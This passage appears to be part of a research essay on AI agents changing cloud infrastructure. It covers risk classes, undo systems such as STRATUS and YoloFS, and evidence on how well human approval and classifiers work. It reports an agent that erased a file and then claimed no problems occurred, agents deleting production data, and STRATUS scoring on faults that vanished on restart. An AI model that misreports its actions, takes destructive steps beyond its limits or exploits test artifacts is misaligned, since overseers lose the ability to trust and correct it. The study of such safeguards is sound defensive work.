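Finally, some changes counted as successes may have faults that nobody has noticed yet. The deployment of UniSuper's private cloud would have counted as a success for a year before Google's system deleted the cloud.

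### Engineers work under the same gap

Like agents, engineers can't fully test infrastructure changes before deployment, but companies still let engineers make them. Engineers deleted 883 Atlassian sites and caused the Cloudflare outage. It would be unfair to require agents to prove that a change is safe when nobody requires this of engineers.

Companies do not usually trust engineers with infrastructure on the strength of their application code alone. A good programmer who joins a new team rarely gets sole control of the production database in the first week. The argument about records applies to that programmer as much as to an agent, so the objection refutes only the stronger claim that agents should never change infrastructure because the changes are hard to test.

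There are also reasons why an agent's mistakes could be harder to contain:

- Engineers know things about their own company that no file contains. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an agent cannot be assumed to know them.
- Agents work faster. With a fault in every thousand changes, an engineer who makes 50 changes a year would cause one about every 20 years, while an agent that makes 50 a day would cause one about every 20 days.
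- Many agents run on the same language model, so, as Stein warns, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

This means that a company should limit how many changes an agent can make before somebody looks at the results, even though it doesn't show that an agent is more likely than an engineer to get a given change wrong.

### Agents can check more than engineers do

Before every change, an agent can read the whole RDS manual, list the snapshots and count the rows in a table. An engineer could too, but probably wouldn't before adding one line. AWS documents the encryption restriction, so an agent that looked it up would avoid that mistake. Careful checking makes faults more likely to be found before deployment, and may prevent some altogether.

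This is the best reason to expect agents to become safer than people at this work, but it has two limits. Reading the current state cannot reveal what a colleague will change an hour later, how much spare capacity the provider will have, or behaviour the provider has never published. Agents also often skip checks they could make. In 94.9% of the *FeatureArc* stages where an agent built on code containing one of its own earlier mistakes, it never noticed the mistake. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of misused files, one agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred.

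A company can set its deployment program to refuse any change to a database until an agent or engineer has looked up the latest snapshot, so the company does not have to rely on the agent to check.

### Judging the change instead of the agent

Whether a person or an agent makes a change, a company can decide how thoroughly to test it by asking what would happen if it were wrong. Krentsel and colleagues recommend lightweight automatic checks for routine changes, and more realistic tests and human attention where the consequences are serious or hard to reverse.

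The three properties that matter most are whether the team can reverse the change, how much a fault would affect in the meantime, and how soon the fault would show. Timing matters because backups expire. The table applies these properties to six changes at the shop. The last column is a judgement, and a team with better backups could reasonably allow more.

| Change | Can the team reverse it? | Reach | When a fault would show | Reasonable freedom for an agent |
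|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a cost label to an application server | Yes, in place | One server | In the plan | Act alone |
| Add two application servers | Yes, except for the money spent | The bill and the quota | Minutes for a refusal, weeks for the cost | Act alone below a spending limit |
| Change the domain's name servers | Yes, but other networks may keep the wrong ones for hours | Every customer | Minutes | Prepare the change for a person to approve |
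| Let outsiders read a storage bucket | The setting yes, the disclosure no | Everyone whose data is in it | Perhaps never | Prepare the change for a person to approve |
| Delete old snapshots of the orders database | No | One database | When someone needs a snapshot | Propose a list, then delete after a delay |
| Add `storage_encrypted = true` to the orders database | Only from a backup | Every order | Minutes, when the shop finds no orders | Rehearse on a restored copy, with deletion blocked in production |

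The same encryption line would belong in the first row if the database held only test data. A rule based only on the code therefore cannot classify the line, and the deployment program has to check what the database contains. If it can't, it should treat the change as highest risk, just as Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts every unknown action in R4.

This caution interrupts people. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Classifying changes helps only if enough harmless ones go through without approval that people still read the remaining requests.

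### Undo and no regression in STRATUS

A company can also move a change up the table by making its effects easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* notes, however, that software can only partly undo an agent's effects on the world, though it can always cut the agent's own context back to an earlier point.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs failing cloud services and takes back repairs that make things worse. One agent detects a failure and another looks for the cause, and both can only read. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The system measures how bad a state *s* is by

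*μ*(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*V* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*L*

*A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines, each with a weight. If the whole system is down, *μ* is infinite.

A repair then works like a database transaction:

1. STRATUS records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures *μ* again. If it is no higher than before, the repair stays.
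4. If it is higher, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one of the paper's examples, installing a faulty program image raises *μ* from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation brings it back to 15. If the assumptions hold, no completed repair leaves the system worse than it was when STRATUS first detected the failure, a guarantee Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression.

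STRATUS makes undo possible by blocking commands that can't be reversed or replacing them with ones that can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. For most other changes, it relies on Kubernetes, which continually adjusts a system to match a stored description, so restoring the old description restores the old set-up.

The researchers tested the system on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab's simulated incidents, using GPT-4o.

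| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 69.2% | 812 s |
| Try another without undoing the first | 23.1% | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 73 s |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer. With only 13 problems the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between nine solved and three is unlikely to be due to chance.

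On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50.0% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This result is less impressive than it looks because, in eight problems, STRATUS took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs. A wrong setting in a real system would remain after a restart.

### Where the no-regression guarantee stops

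The guarantee depends on *μ*, which measures the health of services but not the data they hold. If an agent replaced the orders database with an empty one, the new database could be healthy and raise no alerts, so *μ* would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. STRATUS could prevent the loss only by refusing the deletion, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

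The guarantee also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS can lock out its own agents, but it cannot lock out an engineer using the web console, so restoring the old state could erase the engineer's work. CloudWeaver's locks address part of this problem, but only for changes made through CloudWeaver.

Users can still notice a repair that STRATUS later reverses. While the faulty image is running, *μ* is 30, and the shop's customers experience that state even though the final record omits it.

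### Newer systems for recoverable changes

*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS for recording how to reverse an action only as the agent acts, which means nobody can inspect the reversal steps beforehand. POLAR works out a possible reversal in advance and scores each action by how reversible it is.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) restricts the agent further. The agent can propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, diverting traffic from it or restoring its previous configuration. A small program that the agent cannot alter checks each proposal and carries it out. The list excludes irreversible actions, which a person must authorise separately.

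The program also limits how far the effects of an action can spread. It uses records of recent requests to work out which services depend on each other, because the dependencies change too often for a fixed list. In records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

With these restrictions, the rate at which agents caused harm fell from 77% to 4% in simulation and from 90% to zero on running test systems. The unrestricted agents used GPT-4, so a current model would probably have done less harm without restrictions. The restrictions suit repair better than construction because none of the seven actions can create a database or a network.

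Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to files. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked intentional to the agent, but the user could still reject them because they were held in the separate layer. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

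The same agents did better once they could see and reverse the effects of their commands, which supports the view that changing the environment is part of the remedy. A cloud customer cannot build the same layer alone, because only the provider can delay a database deletion after an agent requests it.

Rollback remains rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and rollback that could undo effects outside the agent in even fewer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

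### What human approval adds

When a change cannot be made recoverable, companies usually ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, for single commands, users approved 97% of requests from the company's coding agent. Most of those requests were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during a coding session was for a clearly dangerous command.

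The testers refused 13.6% of the commands. They did worse as the session went on, with refusals falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the testers' reviews would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The testers had less to lose than an engineer with a real database, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Still, the fall in the testers' performance during the session suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. Anthropic nevertheless advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

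That advice makes sense if people review whole changes more carefully than single commands. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may have rejected many for reasons of taste, but they seem to have read them.

Careful reading can't catch a fault that doesn't show in the material under review. In the drift example, the plan to shrink the database does not show why an engineer had enlarged it. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about automatic reviewers, which share the first agent's blind spots if they work from the same files.

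*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) calls a mistake that passes the visible checks a "silent defect". In a controlled study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. A clearer display may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

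Approval is a better safeguard when the reviewer gets evidence that is not in the plan. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, mediocre reviewers became reliable when they were given test results, but the researchers found it hard to produce equally good checks where no official tests existed. For infrastructure, much of the useful evidence comes from inspecting production. Few reviewers would approve the encryption change by mistake if the agent told them that Terraform will delete a database with ten years of orders, that the last snapshot is 13 hours old, and that the new database will start empty.

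AWS says its operations agent shows the exact operation, the target and the steps for reversing it, then waits for approval. At PocketOS, an approval request that showed the production volume as the target could have prevented the loss. But reviewers need time to read these requests, and AWS warns that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly.

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. The company concludes that being able to intervene matters more than approving every step. Interrupting the agent works well while it is editing files that nobody has deployed. It would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where anyone watching would have had to recognise the mistake before the agent sent its single request.
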